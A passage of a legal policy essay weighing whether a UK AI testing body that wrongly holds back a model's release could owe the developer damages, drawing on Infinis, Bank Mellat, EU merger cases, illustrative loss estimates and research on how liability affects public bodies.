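Infinis claimed £93,454.38 for the first year. For the second, it claimed £2,656,743.84, less anything it could still recover by selling certificates before a deadline in September 2011. The two figures total about £2.75 million. InforMEA's *Infinis Plc Infinis (Re-Gen) Ltd v Gas & Electricity Markets Authority* (2011), a summary of the case, puts the damages at over £3 million, but the judgment does not support that figure, and the court left the final assessment for later.

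Ofgem appealed, arguing that a disputed claim could not be a possession until a court had recognised it. Under that rule, a regulator could have defeated any such claim by disputing it. The Court of Appeal rejected Ofgem's argument because Infinis was relying on an existing legal provision rather than a mere hope, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Lost renewables subsidies successfully claimed as human rights damages* (2013) explains.

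English law generally gives no damages for unlawful official decisions, but Infinis got them because an interference that breaks domestic law cannot be justified under A1P1. A company that shows a public body interfered with its possessions without legal power has therefore also shown a human rights breach, and the Human Rights Act allows damages for that. Thomas Perroud, commenting on UK Human Rights Blog's *ROCing the law* (2011), thought the decision wrong because the Act provides damages for human rights breaches, whereas Ofgem had only broken the rules of a subsidy scheme. David Hart replied that Ofgem had done both, since it had also unlawfully deprived Infinis of something it was entitled to, and the Court of Appeal's decision supports him.

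Infinis had a legal entitlement that many developers would lack. The scheme gave Ofgem no discretion, so once the judge had interpreted the contracts, Ofgem had to issue the certificates. A developer would be in a similar position if an AI Act required the testing body to clear any model that passes certain tests. If the Act instead allows the body to hold a model that it reasonably considers dangerous, the developer has no entitlement to clearance and must rely on its contracts and goodwill. The certificates also made Infinis's loss easy to calculate, whereas nobody can know exactly how many customers a model would have attracted in March.

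### A precautionary order that went wrong

*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* is closer to an AI hold because the government was trying to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The order lasted a year, and in 2013 a majority of the Supreme Court held that it had been unlawful.

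In a passage quoted in the High Court's *Mellat v HM Treasury* (2015), Lord Sumption said for the majority that the possible consequences of nuclear proliferation were serious enough to justify precaution and that the Treasury needed a large margin of judgement. But the Treasury had singled out one bank for a problem common to international banking. Comparable Iranian banks could still do business in London if they obeyed the existing sanctions and warnings. The Treasury had not explained why those measures were sufficient for them but not for Bank Mellat, and Iran could use another bank instead. The Treasury had also made the order without first letting Bank Mellat put its case.

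A testing body could easily make the same mistake, because it receives models one at a time. Suppose its testers find that a new model can break into a simulated network, but three rival models already on sale can do the same. Holding back the new model might achieve very little, because attackers could use one of the rivals. The testing body would need to show that the new model was more dangerous than those rivals, perhaps because it was much cheaper to run or succeeded far more often.

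The testing body should also be careful about timing. In the running example, it had the model for two weeks and ordered the hold on the Friday before launch. If it did not ask the developer for an explanation in that time, a court would want to know why.

After winning in the Supreme Court, Bank Mellat claimed damages of about $4 billion. Lord Sumption's judgment had recorded the bank's own estimate that it was losing about $25 million in revenue a year. The later claim covered much more, including business around the world, subsidiaries and income that the bank said it would keep losing after the order expired. Most of the claim was for future earnings.

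The Treasury therefore wanted to limit damages to the bank's possessions, much as the Court of Appeal had done in *Breyer* a few days earlier. The High Court refused, according to JHA's *bank mellat v hm treasury preliminary issues in favour of the bank*. Damages depended on whether the breach had directly caused each loss, which was a question for the full trial. In 2016 the Court of Appeal rejected Bank Mellat's claim for the other bank's lost earnings but let most of the case continue, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Bank Mellat’s $4bn claim* (2016).

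The two sides settled in June 2019, before trial. By then the government had spent £35 million on its defence (Browning, 2019, *U.K. Settles $1.6 Billion Damages Claim Brought by Iranian Bank*).

It is less clear how much the bank received. Lester (2019), in *Bank Mellat settles UK sanctions damages claim*, says the government settled for £1.25 billion. Wintour (2019), in *UK Settles £1.3bn Claim by Iranian Bank Over Trade Ban Damages*, says the sum was undisclosed and the claim was for £1.3 billion. Lester also reports that the bank had reduced its claim to about £1.27 billion plus interest, so the £1.25 billion could be another estimate of the claim. The case shows that a precautionary order can lead to a claim of more than a billion pounds, but it is not reliable evidence that the government paid that much.

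### Limits in the Human Rights Act

Even if a developer proves a breach, section 8 of the Human Rights Act allows a court to award damages only if they are necessary to give the developer just satisfaction, taking into account any other remedy. If a judge suspended the hold after two days, that might be enough without damages. But if the ruling came after four weeks, quashing the hold would not recover the sales lost in March, and the developer could rely on *Infinis* to seek damages.

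The court must also consider how the European Court of Human Rights awards compensation. UK judges have found few clear principles in its awards, but they generally try to put the claimant in the position it would have been in without the breach. They usually compensate a clear and significant financial loss in full. In the High Court case *Nigel Mott v Environment Agency* (2019), both sides agreed that the breach must have directly caused the loss but that the loss need not have been foreseeable. The European court sometimes reduces an award when the figures are uncertain, and a UK judge might do the same if a claim relies on a developer's sales forecasts.

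Section 7 normally gives a claimant one year from the act it complains about, but a claimant seeking judicial review must act promptly and within three months at the latest. A developer that skips judicial review because the hold is already over could lose its chance of damages. Mott did not challenge the catch limits for 2015 to 2018 in time, and the judge refused to assume that they were unlawful, so he got nothing for those years. A developer that wants damages should therefore ask for a ruling on whether the hold was lawful within that time limit, even if the model is already on sale.

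Under section 6 of the Human Rights Act, a public body does not act unlawfully if an Act of Parliament required it to do what it did, even if the result is incompatible with A1P1. If an AI Act required the testing body to hold every model above a certain size for four weeks, a court could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but the declaration would not suspend the Act or compensate anyone. If the Act instead allowed the body to order a hold, the body would have to use that discretion in a way that respects A1P1.

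Section 9 of the Human Rights Act stops courts from awarding damages under the Act for a judicial act done in good faith, except in some cases where a person has been detained. A developer that lost sales because a judge ordered the hold would therefore have to argue that the testing body breached A1P1 by applying for the injunction, perhaps by giving the judge misleading evidence. The testing body would reply that the judge's order caused the loss.

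The developer could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the UK courts. Section 9 does not bind that court, and the UK is responsible there for the acts of its judges as well as its officials. The Jains obtained their settlement through that court, even though a magistrate had ordered their nursing home closed.

### If the hold was unlawful

Suppose the model was too small for the Act to cover, so the testing body had no power to order the hold. The developer had signed contracts worth £2 million in March revenue and expected another £6 million from people who had not yet subscribed. A court should find a breach of A1P1 because the unauthorised hold interfered with the signed contracts. The developer does not have to show that the hold was a taking or prove a 95% loss, and the testing body's good faith does not matter. Damages are likely because no other remedy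 would make up for the loss.

But the developer may not recover the full £2 million. HomeSun lost a subsidy rate that was available only until a deadline, and Infinis's certificates became impossible to sell. A hospital that has signed up for a year of access, however, can start four weeks late and still pay for twelve months. The developer then loses only the cost of the delay, unless the hospital cancels or the contract has a fixed end date.

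The £6 million from new subscribers is probably the larger loss and the harder one to recover. Under *Breyer*, it is future income, which A1P1 does not protect. The developer would rely on the High Court's ruling in *Bank Mellat* and argue that, because the hold also interfered with its contracts, it can claim for every loss that the breach directly caused. But *Breyer* is a Court of Appeal decision and carries more authority, and *Bank Mellat* settled before a judge decided how far its approach extends. A cautious developer would expect to recover only its losses on signed contracts and would use its claim for the rest to negotiate a settlement.

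The claim is also weaker if the hold was unlawful only because of a minor procedural error. A judge might decide that a ruling in the developer's favour was enough to provide just satisfaction without damages.

### If the hold was lawful but mistaken

Suppose the Act did cover the model, and the testing body honestly relied on the break-in, not knowing that its own testers had left the password in a file. The hold would interfere with the same contracts, but this time the body would have the power to order it. The court would ask whether the hold's aim was important enough, whether the hold was rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the result was fair to the developer.

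Preventing serious cyberattacks is clearly important, and holding a model that appears able to carry them out is a rational response. The developer's best argument is probably that the testing body could have allowed sales to hospitals and banks that it had checked, while keeping the model from the general public. But courts allow a wide margin of judgement on questions like this, and they would judge the decision mainly by what the body knew in February. The discovery of the password in late March would not make the hold a breach. The developer would probably bear the whole loss, as the owners of controlled property usually do. (*Eastside Cheese*, a case on an emergency food ban that a later section covers, points the same way.)

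The hold would be unlawful if checking the logs was such an obvious step that no reasonable testing body would have skipped it. The developer could then claim damages without proving that the testers owed it a duty of care. Judges do not often find a public body that unreasonable, particularly when it had to decide within days.

A hold can also become unlawful after it starts. If the developer found the password on 8 March and told the testing body, the body would have to reconsider the hold. Keeping it until 29 March without a good reason could breach A1P1 for those three weeks, even if the first week was justified.

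Earlier assurances can also affect whether a hold strikes a fair balance. In *Breyer*, Lord Dyson held that the department could lawfully consult on its proposal but that the proposal failed to strike a fair balance. The department had encouraged companies to invest and promised not to make retrospective changes. It also expected to save £1.6 billion, about eight times what the companies were claiming. A hold produces no comparable saving from which the government could pay compensation. But if the testing body told a developer in January that it had no objection to the launch, and the developer signed contracts in reliance on that, a sudden hold in February would be harder to defend as fair.

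## How large could a claim for a delayed AI release be?

A four-week UK hold might cost a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue about $6 million in profit. That estimate rests on six assumptions, and other defensible assumptions give figures from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $70 million. The developer might claim far more than this, but in comparable European cases companies that claimed more than a billion euros received almost nothing.

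### From $50 billion to $6 million

None of the percentages below comes from a developer's accounts. They are there to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | $50 billion a year | $50 billion |
| UK share of revenue | 5% | $2.5 billion a year |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 10% | $250 million a year |
| Length of the hold | 4 weeks out of 52 | $19.2 million delayed |
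| Share of those sales lost, not just postponed | 50% | $9.6 million lost |
| Costs the developer avoids | 40% of the lost revenue | $5.8 million of lost profit |

The 10% has to be a net figure, because many of the new model's customers already pay for an older one, and the developer loses nothing from those who keep paying for the older model in March.

Compensation covers lost profit, not lost revenue, so the costs a developer avoids because of the delay must be subtracted. Every answer a model gives uses computing power, so a developer that sells less also spends less. The avoided costs would be smaller if the developer had rented servers for the launch and couldn't use them for anything else. The developer could also add the cost of a second advertising campaign to its claim.

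The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | Lost profit | High value | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK share of revenue | 2% | $2.3 million | 10% | $11.5 million |
| Extra revenue from the model | 5% | $2.9 million | 30% | $17.3 million |
| Share of sales lost | 20% | $2.3 million | 80% | $9.2 million |
| Avoided costs | 60% | $3.8 million | 20% | $7.7 million |
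| Length of the hold | 2 weeks | $2.9 million | 12 weeks | $17.3 million |

A four-week hold costs the developer about $300,000 if the first four assumptions all take their low values, and $74 million if they all take their high values. Neither combination is likely, but a claimant's expert will lean towards the high values and the testing body's expert towards the low ones, so their estimates could well be far apart. In the perindopril case, the two sides' figures were £27 million and £400,000.

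The AI Security Institute has a reported budget of £80 million a year. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the central estimate is £4.4 million, or between 5% and 6% of that budget. That is also nearly a third of the £15 million or more in research grants that the Institute lists as part of its work. Three mistaken holds in a year would cost about £13 million, which would strain the Institute's budget but not force it to close. In the extreme case, a single hold would cost $74 million (£57 million), which is most of a year's funding.

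These figures assume that the law compensates the whole loss, but under A1P1 it may compensate only losses on signed contracts. If a quarter of the developer's March revenue came from such contracts, the £4.4 million would fall to about £1.1 million. It would probably fall further, because customers with signed contracts are the most likely to wait for the release.

### If the developer delays the release everywhere

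Suppose the developer responds to the UK hold by postponing the launch in every country, and the new model would have added $5 billion a year to its worldwide revenue. A four-week delay would then affect about $385 million of revenue. With the same allowances for postponed sales and avoided costs, the lost profit would be about $115 million, or £89 million, which is more than the Institute's annual budget.

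The developer would have to show that the UK hold caused the delay in other countries, where the hold had no legal force. The best evidence on this comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records when each one reached the US, the EU and the UK. The 7% and 11% that Smith cited for the UK and the EU come from this study. For Meta alone, the figures were about 15% and 26%.

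These companies already launch in America without waiting for Britain when they have to, so a testing body would ask why this developer could not have done the same. The developer might answer that its British and American customers share a system that is hard to split, but the study makes that harder to believe.

If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the only safe way to obey a UK hold may be to publish them nowhere, because people in Britain can download the files once they are online in any country. The revenue at stake is also harder to measure, because the developer gives the model away and earns money from it only indirectly.

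### Would the model have launched anyway?

A claimant has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the hold, starting with the launch date. If the developer would not have released the model on 1 March anyway, the hold cost it nothing until the day the model would have been ready.

GovAI's study shows that many other things can delay a launch. It found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than text-only models. If the new model in the running example has a voice feature, and the developer's lawyers were still worried in late February about the recordings used to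 train it, the testing body will want to see the lawyers' emails as evidence that the launch would have been delayed anyway.

The study can't show what would have happened to a particular model. The researchers had to infer the companies' reasons from public sources, and companies may prefer to blame regulators for a delay that had several causes. The companies' practice has also changed, as none of the four delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the UK or the EU in the first five months of 2026. This recent practice supports a developer's claim that it would have launched in Britain on time.

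*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to weigh release delays when they design AI rules. His point is about British users getting models late, and the study does not estimate how much money the developers lost.

Developers also hold models back because they are worried about them. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because of what it called "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recounts that the company shared the model with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and later released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to everyone. GovAI lists two other models from early 2026, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, that went only to selected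 users. If a UK body had held one of these models, the developer could have claimed only for lost sales to the selected organisations, because it had never planned a public launch.

Some of the sales a developer loses during a hold might have been lost anyway. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to take both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak, which is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. If a four-week UK hold on Fable 5 had begun on launch day, it would have caused the loss of British sales for those three days. After that, Anthropic would have had nothing to sell in Britain for as long as the American order lasted, with or without the UK hold.

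In the running example, the developer's own caution could halve the claim. Even if the testing body had sent it the result of the break-in test and ordered nothing, the developer's safety policy might have required it to stop and investigate rather than launch three days later. If the investigation would have taken two weeks, the hold caused only two of the four weeks of delay, and the central estimate falls from $5.8 million to $2.9 million.

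The developer might reply that its engineers would have found the password in an hour. That could well be true, but the testing body will then ask why they didn't find it during the hold, and whether anyone gave them the logs. A developer that wants to preserve its claim should ask for the logs in writing on the first day.

What a developer tells the public can conflict with what it has to tell a court. If a company has said it is willing to delay any model it has doubts about, the testing body can use that statement as evidence against the company's claim.

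### Were the sales lost or only late?

The assumption that half the delayed sales are lost is the weakest of the six, because the share lost depends on how customers pay. The hospital with a year's contract still pays for twelve months. But a software company that pays for each request has either taken the work it needed done in March to a rival's model or left it undone, and it won't buy twice as much in April to make up for it.

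The size of the claim also depends on when the developer releases its next model. If the successor comes out on a fixed date, a four-week hold gives the held model four fewer weeks on sale. If the successor also comes out four weeks late, most of the revenue is only delayed.

Some customers may still have been able to buy access during a hold. GovAI found that the web app for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU 71 days after the US, but that software developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day. If a UK hold covered only the public app, a court would expect some business customers to have bought access through the interface instead, and would exclude those sales from the loss.

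A developer has one advantage over Krka, which had no comparable launch. A model held only in Britain still goes on sale in other countries on the original date. Suppose the developer's earlier models consistently earned one and a half times as much in Britain as in Canada. If the new model has earned $100 million in Canada by the end of the year, it should have earned about $150 million in Britain. If it earned $140 million there, the lost revenue is about $10 million, before subtracting avoided costs. The $140 million already includes sales that were delayed rather than lost, so nobody has to estimate them separately.

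The method's accuracy depends on how well the two countries match. A rival might have cut its British prices that spring, or the NHS might have signed a contract with someone else for unrelated reasons. A difference of $10 million in $150 million is also small enough to be chance, and the shorter the hold, the harder it is to see its effect in the sales figures.

### What happened to the billion-euro claims

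Between 2003 and 2017, four companies sued the European Commission, the EU's executive body, over decisions that had blocked a merger or taken a medicine off the market. All four had persuaded a court to annul the decision before they sued. Together they asked for more than €3.4 billion plus £518 million, and received €50,000.

| Company | Decision | Commission's error | Claim | Ruling | Payment |
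|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Blocked its merger with Legrand, 2001 | Breached its right to defend itself | About €1.7 billion | Serious breach, but Schneider's own choice caused the main loss | €50,000 |
| MyTravel | Blocked its purchase of First Choice, 1999 | Did not prove that the merger would harm competition | £518 million | Errors not serious enough | Nothing |
| UPS | Blocked its purchase of TNT, 2013 | Did not show UPS the final version of an economic model | €1.742 billion | Serious breach, but it did not cause the losses | Nothing |
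| Artegodan | Ordered the withdrawal of its slimming drug, 2000 | Had no power to make the order | €1.43 million | No sufficiently serious breach | Nothing |

A company that sues an EU institution has to prove unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them. Annulment of the institution's decision does not by itself prove the kind of unlawful conduct that leads to damages. In *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010), the General Court explained that the institution must have committed a "sufficiently serious breach" of a rule meant to give rights to individuals. The main test is whether the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion".

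If the institution had little or no discretion, an ordinary breach may be enough, but not automatically. The judges also consider how complicated the situation was, how clear the rule was, and whether the mistake was deliberate or inexcusable. In the end they ask whether an authority taking ordinary care would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The court said the test exists so that the fear of paying damages does not stop institutions from using their powers, while victims of flagrant misconduct can still recover compensation.

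### Errors that were not serious enough

MyTravel, a British holiday company formerly called Airtours, failed this test. The judges who annulled the merger ban in 2002 had found "a series of errors of assessment". According to City AM's *Thomas Cook loses EC case*, the company then claimed three years of profits it would have earned from First Choice, plus the £10 million it had spent on the failed bid.

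In *MyTravel Group v Commission* (2008), the Court of First Instance of the European Communities accepted that a bad enough economic analysis could in principle lead to damages. But it allowed for the difficulty of predicting how a few large competitors would behave, the short deadlines for merger decisions and the Commission's discretion. It therefore found that the errors that had led to the merger ban being annulled were not serious enough to justify damages.

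Artegodan's case is closer to a hold, because a public authority stopped a company from selling a product to protect public health. The drug, Tenuate Retard, contained the appetite suppressant amfepramone. In 1996 the EU's committee of medicines experts judged the substance by its short-term effects and let it stay on sale. Three years later the committee, which had found no new risk, decided that an obesity treatment should work in the long term, and the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the substance. The drug was off sale in Germany from March 2002 until November 2003, a year after the court had annulled the Commission's order.

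The General Court rejected the claim for damages. It held that the rules dividing power between the Commission and the member states exist to organise government, not to protect drug companies, so breaking them could not make the EU liable. It also held that the Commission had broken the rule on when a medicine can be withdrawn, but excused this because the rule was imprecise, there was no precedent and public health took priority.

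On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union corrected part of this reasoning in *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012). It held that an institution that acts without power can be liable if it also breaks a rule that protects the company. That did not help Artegodan, because the court thought the Commission had respected the rule on withdrawal after all. In the court's view, a new consensus among doctors about how to judge obesity drugs was enough to justify withdrawing one, even without new data about the drug itself.

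So a company lost 20 months of sales because of an order the Commission had no power to make, and received no compensation. A developer in Britain could be compensated on similar facts if the hold interfered with its possessions, because under *Infinis* it would not have to prove that the mistake was serious.

### Losses the error did not cause

In both Schneider and UPS, the judges held that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach by denying the company a fair chance to defend itself. The claims failed because of what the companies did afterwards.

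Schneider had already bought 98.7% of Legrand, another French maker of electrical equipment, when the Commission blocked the merger and ordered it to sell. In July 2002 Schneider agreed to sell Legrand to a group of investors, but kept the right to cancel by 5 December if it paid €180 million. On 22 October the court annulled the Commission's decisions. The Commission reopened its inquiry and warned that it still saw a problem, and Schneider let the sale go ahead.

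A lower court awarded Schneider two thirds of the discount it had given the buyers in return for a later completion date. The European Court of Justice overturned that award in *Commission v Schneider Electric* (2009) because the deadline for selling had moved to February 2003, so Schneider did not have to complete in December. The threat of having to pay €180 million did not change this, since Schneider had itself agreed to that clause. Schneider could recover only the cost of taking part in the reopened inquiry, which the court set at €50,000 in *European Commission v Schneider Electric SA* (2010).

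This seems harsh, because Schneider could have kept Legrand only by paying €180 million and then persuading an authority that had just repeated its objections. But the ruling shows that a court may readily treat a company's commercial decision as the real cause of its loss, even when the company would not have faced that decision without the unlawful order.

UPS claimed €1.638 billion for the savings it had expected from combining its business with TNT's, and €131 million for a fee it paid TNT when the deal collapsed. It added €2.4 million in legal costs and subtracted the €29 million it had saved by not completing the merger. On 11 January 2013 the Commission told UPS that it intended to block the deal. Three days later, more than two weeks before the formal decision, UPS announced it was abandoning the deal.

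The judges considered that that announcement broke the causal link. The merger agreement would have let UPS extend its offer, but UPS never did, and it did not make a rival bid when FedEx offered to buy TNT in 2015. UPS argued that it could not legally go ahead with a merger the Commission had prohibited. In *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed UPS's appeal, mainly because UPS had disputed only the lower court's reading of the evidence. The judgment is therefore weaker authority than it looks for the view that withdrawing always defeats a claim.

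UPS's claim for the termination fee failed because UPS and TNT had freely agreed who would bear the risk of a refusal. If a developer promises a cloud company £1 million in the event of a late UK launch, its claim for that money could fail for the same reason. UPS also argued that it had at least lost a chance of completing the merger, which might have been worth part of the claim, but it raised this too late. A developer would be wise to claim for the full loss and, as an alternative, for the lost chance from the beginning.

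The company's public statements need the same care. Announcing on the first day of the hold that it has cancelled its UK launch would be much more expensive than announcing that it will launch on the day the hold ends.

### The EU's AI Act and a UK hold

If the Commission wrongly restricted an AI model under the EU's AI Act, the developer would have to meet the same three conditions. GovAI gives August 2026 as the date from which the Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable. Like UPS, a developer that never saw the test results used against it would have a serious breach but would still have to prove its loss. A developer that saw the results and thought the Commission had misunderstood them would be in MyTravel's position and would probably lose. The unchecked logs fall somewhere in between, because testing a new model in two weeks is difficult but looking for a password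 left behind by the tester's own staff is easy.

The EU test would not apply to a UK hold, and the four cases would be a poor guide to how much a British court might award. Three of them concerned mergers that never happened or that the company had to undo, so the claims depended on forecasts of many years' profits. A held model goes on sale a month later, and its actual sales limit how much either side can exaggerate.

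The legal route affects the size of the payment even more. Apotex and Krka together received more than £44 million under cross-undertakings without having to prove that anyone had made a serious mistake. If a testing body gave a cross-undertaking, the $6 million estimate would be a reasonable starting point for what it might have to pay. If the developer instead had to prove a serious breach, it would most likely receive nothing.

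## Would the risk of paying make a testing body reluctant to delay a launch?

The risk of paying could make a testing body reluctant to delay a launch, particularly if the money came out of its own budget and it suffered little of the harm from a dangerous model it let through. It is hard to say how strong the effect would be. Research on public bodies has found that liability makes them less timid than judges have often assumed, but it concerns road repairs and bank supervision, where a single decision seldom matters as much as a hold on a powerful AI model.

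### When is a hold worth ordering?

A short calculation shows how liability could distort the decision. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

On the Friday before a launch, the testing body has to order a hold or let the release go ahead. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- H is the harm that a hold would prevent if the model is dangerous.
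- D is the developer's loss from the hold.
- a is the share of H that the body feels, for example through public blame or its staff's own distress.
- l is the share of D that the body feels, for example because it has to compensate the developer.

A body that weighs only what it feels will order a hold when

p × a × H > (1 − p) × l × D

The left side is the harm the body expects to feel if it allows the release, and the right side is the loss it expects to feel from a needless hold. Multiplying out the right side and collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (aH + lD) > lD. The body therefore orders a hold whenever the chance of danger is above this threshold:

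p = lD / (aH + lD)

Suppose the harm (H) would be £2 billion and the developer's loss (D) would be £20 million, more than four times the previous section's central estimate of £4.4 million. A body that gave full weight to both amounts would order a hold if the chance of danger were above about 1% (£20 million divided by £2.02 billion). That is also the right threshold for society if H and D include everyone's gains and losses.

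| Share of the harm the body feels (a) | Share of the developer's loss it feels (l) | Chance of danger above which it orders a hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0% | Any chance above zero |

A body that compensates the developer in full but bears only a hundredth of the harm will not delay a launch unless the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Take a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm to society from releasing it is £400 million, and the expected loss from holding it needlessly is £16 million. The body bears £4 million of that harm but all of the £16 million loss, so it allows the release.

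A body that bears none of the developer's loss makes the opposite mistake. If the chance of danger is 0.1%, it orders the hold even though the expected harm is £2 million and the developer's expected loss is almost £20 million, wasting about £18 million. It would take more than 20 such holds to waste as much as the one bad release. This seems a good argument for immunity.

But that argument depends heavily on the £2 billion figure. If a dangerous model would do only £100 million of harm, the right threshold rises to 17%. Releasing the model with a 20% chance of danger then costs society a net £4 million, while the needless hold wastes almost £20 million.

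Compensation does not distort the decision if the body feels the same share of the developer's loss from a delay as it does of the harm from a release. In the example, a body that feels 1% of the harm should feel 1% of the developer's loss, or £200,000. But if Parliament required a testing body to compensate developers and changed nothing else, the body would probably be liable only for delaying launches. People harmed by a model it had let through would have trouble suing it, for the same reason that the children lost in *Poole*.

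The calculation assumes that the body pays whenever a hold proves needless, as it might under a cross-undertaking. If it had to pay only for carelessness, a careful body would owe nothing, so it would have no financial reason to release a model it suspected was unsafe. It might still worry that a court would mistake a reasonable error for a careless one.

The calculation also uses a fixed chance of danger, but liability could affect how hard the body works to find out what that chance is. A body that pays for needless holds has a stronger reason to spend an hour checking the logs for a stray password. It may also look harder for alternatives left out of the calculation, such as a one-week hold or sales only to checked customers.

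The formula's biggest simplification is to treat the testing body like a company protecting its profits. De Mot and Faure point out in *State Liability* that the economics of accident law has largely concentrated on people and businesses pursuing their own interests, and less on public authorities. Officials at a testing body do not take home the money it saves, and many may have joined to prevent disasters. Evidence is therefore needed to establish whether they would respond to liability as the formula predicts.

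### The Supreme Court stops assuming

UK judges have usually assumed an answer to that question, as Lord Mance did in *Sinaloa Gold*. Nine years later, the Supreme Court took a more demanding approach in a dispute over legal costs.

In 2016 the CMA fined the drug companies Pfizer and Flynn almost £90 million for charging excessive prices for an epilepsy medicine. They appealed, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal set aside part of the decision and ordered the CMA to pay some of their costs. The Court of Appeal cancelled that order. It thought a public body that loses a case while carrying out its functions should normally pay none of the other side's costs unless it has behaved unreasonably.

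The CMA defended this rule by arguing that regulators might become more cautious if they had to pay costs even when they had acted reasonably (City A.M.'s *UK competitions watchdog told to cover pharma firms’ costs after investigation failed*). In *Competition and Markets Authority v Flynn Pharma Ltd and another* (2022), all five UK Supreme Court justices rejected the general rule. They agreed that a "chilling effect" on a public body is an important consideration, but held that a court cannot assume one merely because the body acts in the public interest. The court must consider the particular body and the kind of decision it is defending.

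Bristows' *Chilling CMA enforcement or deterring meritorious appeals?* (2022) sets out why Lady Rose, who wrote the judgment, thought the CMA was unlikely to be deterred. It could set costs orders off against its income from fines. It had also recently opened cases against Google and Apple, even though the tribunal had long ordered it to pay costs when it lost. Macfarlanes' *The Supreme Court reinstates the Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment* gives another of her reasons, that the CMA takes a limited number of decisions each year, far fewer than councils, the police and professional disciplinary bodies.

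Lady Rose also saw a benefit in making the CMA pay. She drew on judicial review cases in which judges had said the risk of costs would "encourage better decision-making within Government" and make departments more realistic about which cases to defend.

The new investigations are weak evidence that paying costs has no effect, because nobody knows how many the CMA would have opened if it had never had to pay. The CMA can also cover its costs orders from fines, so its willingness to investigate shows little about how a regulator would act if it had to cut its own work to pay.

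Like the CMA, a testing body would make few decisions. The four developers in GovAI's study released 375 language models in eight years, fewer than 50 a year, and a testing body would hold only some of them. But it would have no income from fines unless Parliament let it impose them, and damages for a long hold could be much larger than legal costs. The body might argue that it is closer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which disciplines solicitors and, according to the New Law Journal (2022), kept its protection from costs orders after the case.

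*Flynn* was only about costs, so *Sinaloa Gold* still governs cross-undertakings. But a developer asking for one could use *Flynn* to argue that the testing body should explain why the risk of paying would change its own decisions.

### Looking for a general answer

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, had already looked for evidence about public bodies in general. In a July 2008 consultation paper, it proposed allowing damages in judicial review when a public body had shown "serious fault", which would have made some claims easier. It also proposed requiring serious fault, rather than ordinary carelessness, in negligence claims over "truly public" acts, which would have made those claims harder.

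Richard Percival, who managed the team responsible, recounts in *The challenge of public law law reform* (2019) that the team asked Alex Marsh, a professor of social policy, to review the research on whether liability makes officials defensive or improves their work. Marsh covered mainly British and American studies and concluded that there was no general answer, because the effect depended on the features of the public body. The Supreme Court held roughly the same in *Flynn*, 14 years after Marsh's review.

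The Commission also examined the judicial reviews heard in 2007. Claimants won 121 of them, and the Commission thought 18 of those (15%) involved serious fault. If unlawful holds were similar, about one in seven would lead to damages under this test. That is only a rough guide, because judicial review covers subjects as different as housing and immigration, and no court had yet interpreted the test the Commission was applying.

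The proposals met strong opposition. Lord Hoffmann, a former law lord, called them "an absolutely terrible idea" that would add to public bodies' financial burdens and draw judges into choices about spending priorities (Counsel's *Hoffmann wants public body proposal dropped* (2009)). The government completely rejected the main proposals in its reply, about six months after the consultation closed.

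The Law Commission could not show what its proposals would cost, because it had no reliable figures for the compensation that public bodies were already paying, and meetings with Treasury officials did not produce any. In *Administrative Redress* (2010), it dropped the proposals but maintained that there were good arguments for reform. It asked the government to start publishing the figures. The Commission later recorded that the government ran a pilot in two departments and then decided not to require them. The government's objections to the proposals were partly practical, and the figures would have helped to test those objections.

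### Councils that stopped mending roads

The most detailed study of how public bodies in Britain and Ireland respond to liability is *The Public Management of Liability Risks*, which focuses on roads. Halliday, Ilan and Scott chose roads because they produce more compensation claims against councils than any other service. They sent a survey to every council in Scotland and Ireland. In 2008 and 2009 they also studied seven councils closely, spending a month at each of the three in Scotland and less time at the four in Ireland.

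Irish law came close to the one-sided liability in the calculation above. A council could be liable for repairing a road badly but not for leaving it in disrepair, so a council that cared only about avoiding claims would have made no repairs.

One-sided liability led some Irish councils to stop maintaining certain roads, as predicted, but most did not, and a few went looking for defects to repair. The engineers wanted good roads and residents complained about bad ones, and these pressures often mattered more than the risk of a claim.

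Scottish councils could not withdraw in this way, because they had a legal duty to maintain their roads. They concentrated instead on following a national code of practice, which courts and claims handlers treated as good evidence that a council had taken reasonable care. This sometimes protected the council more than the public. In one town, buses kept mounting the kerb and breaking up the pavement. Workmen patched it at each inspection, though they expected the patch to fail quickly. Each patch still reduced the council's legal risk until the next inspection or complaint, which could be months away.

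Liability might likewise lead a testing body to adopt a checklist that looks thorough in court, with every item signed, without learning much about what a new model can do. A requirement to check the logs for passwords would have prevented the mistake in the running example, but the next mistake would probably involve something nobody had thought to list.

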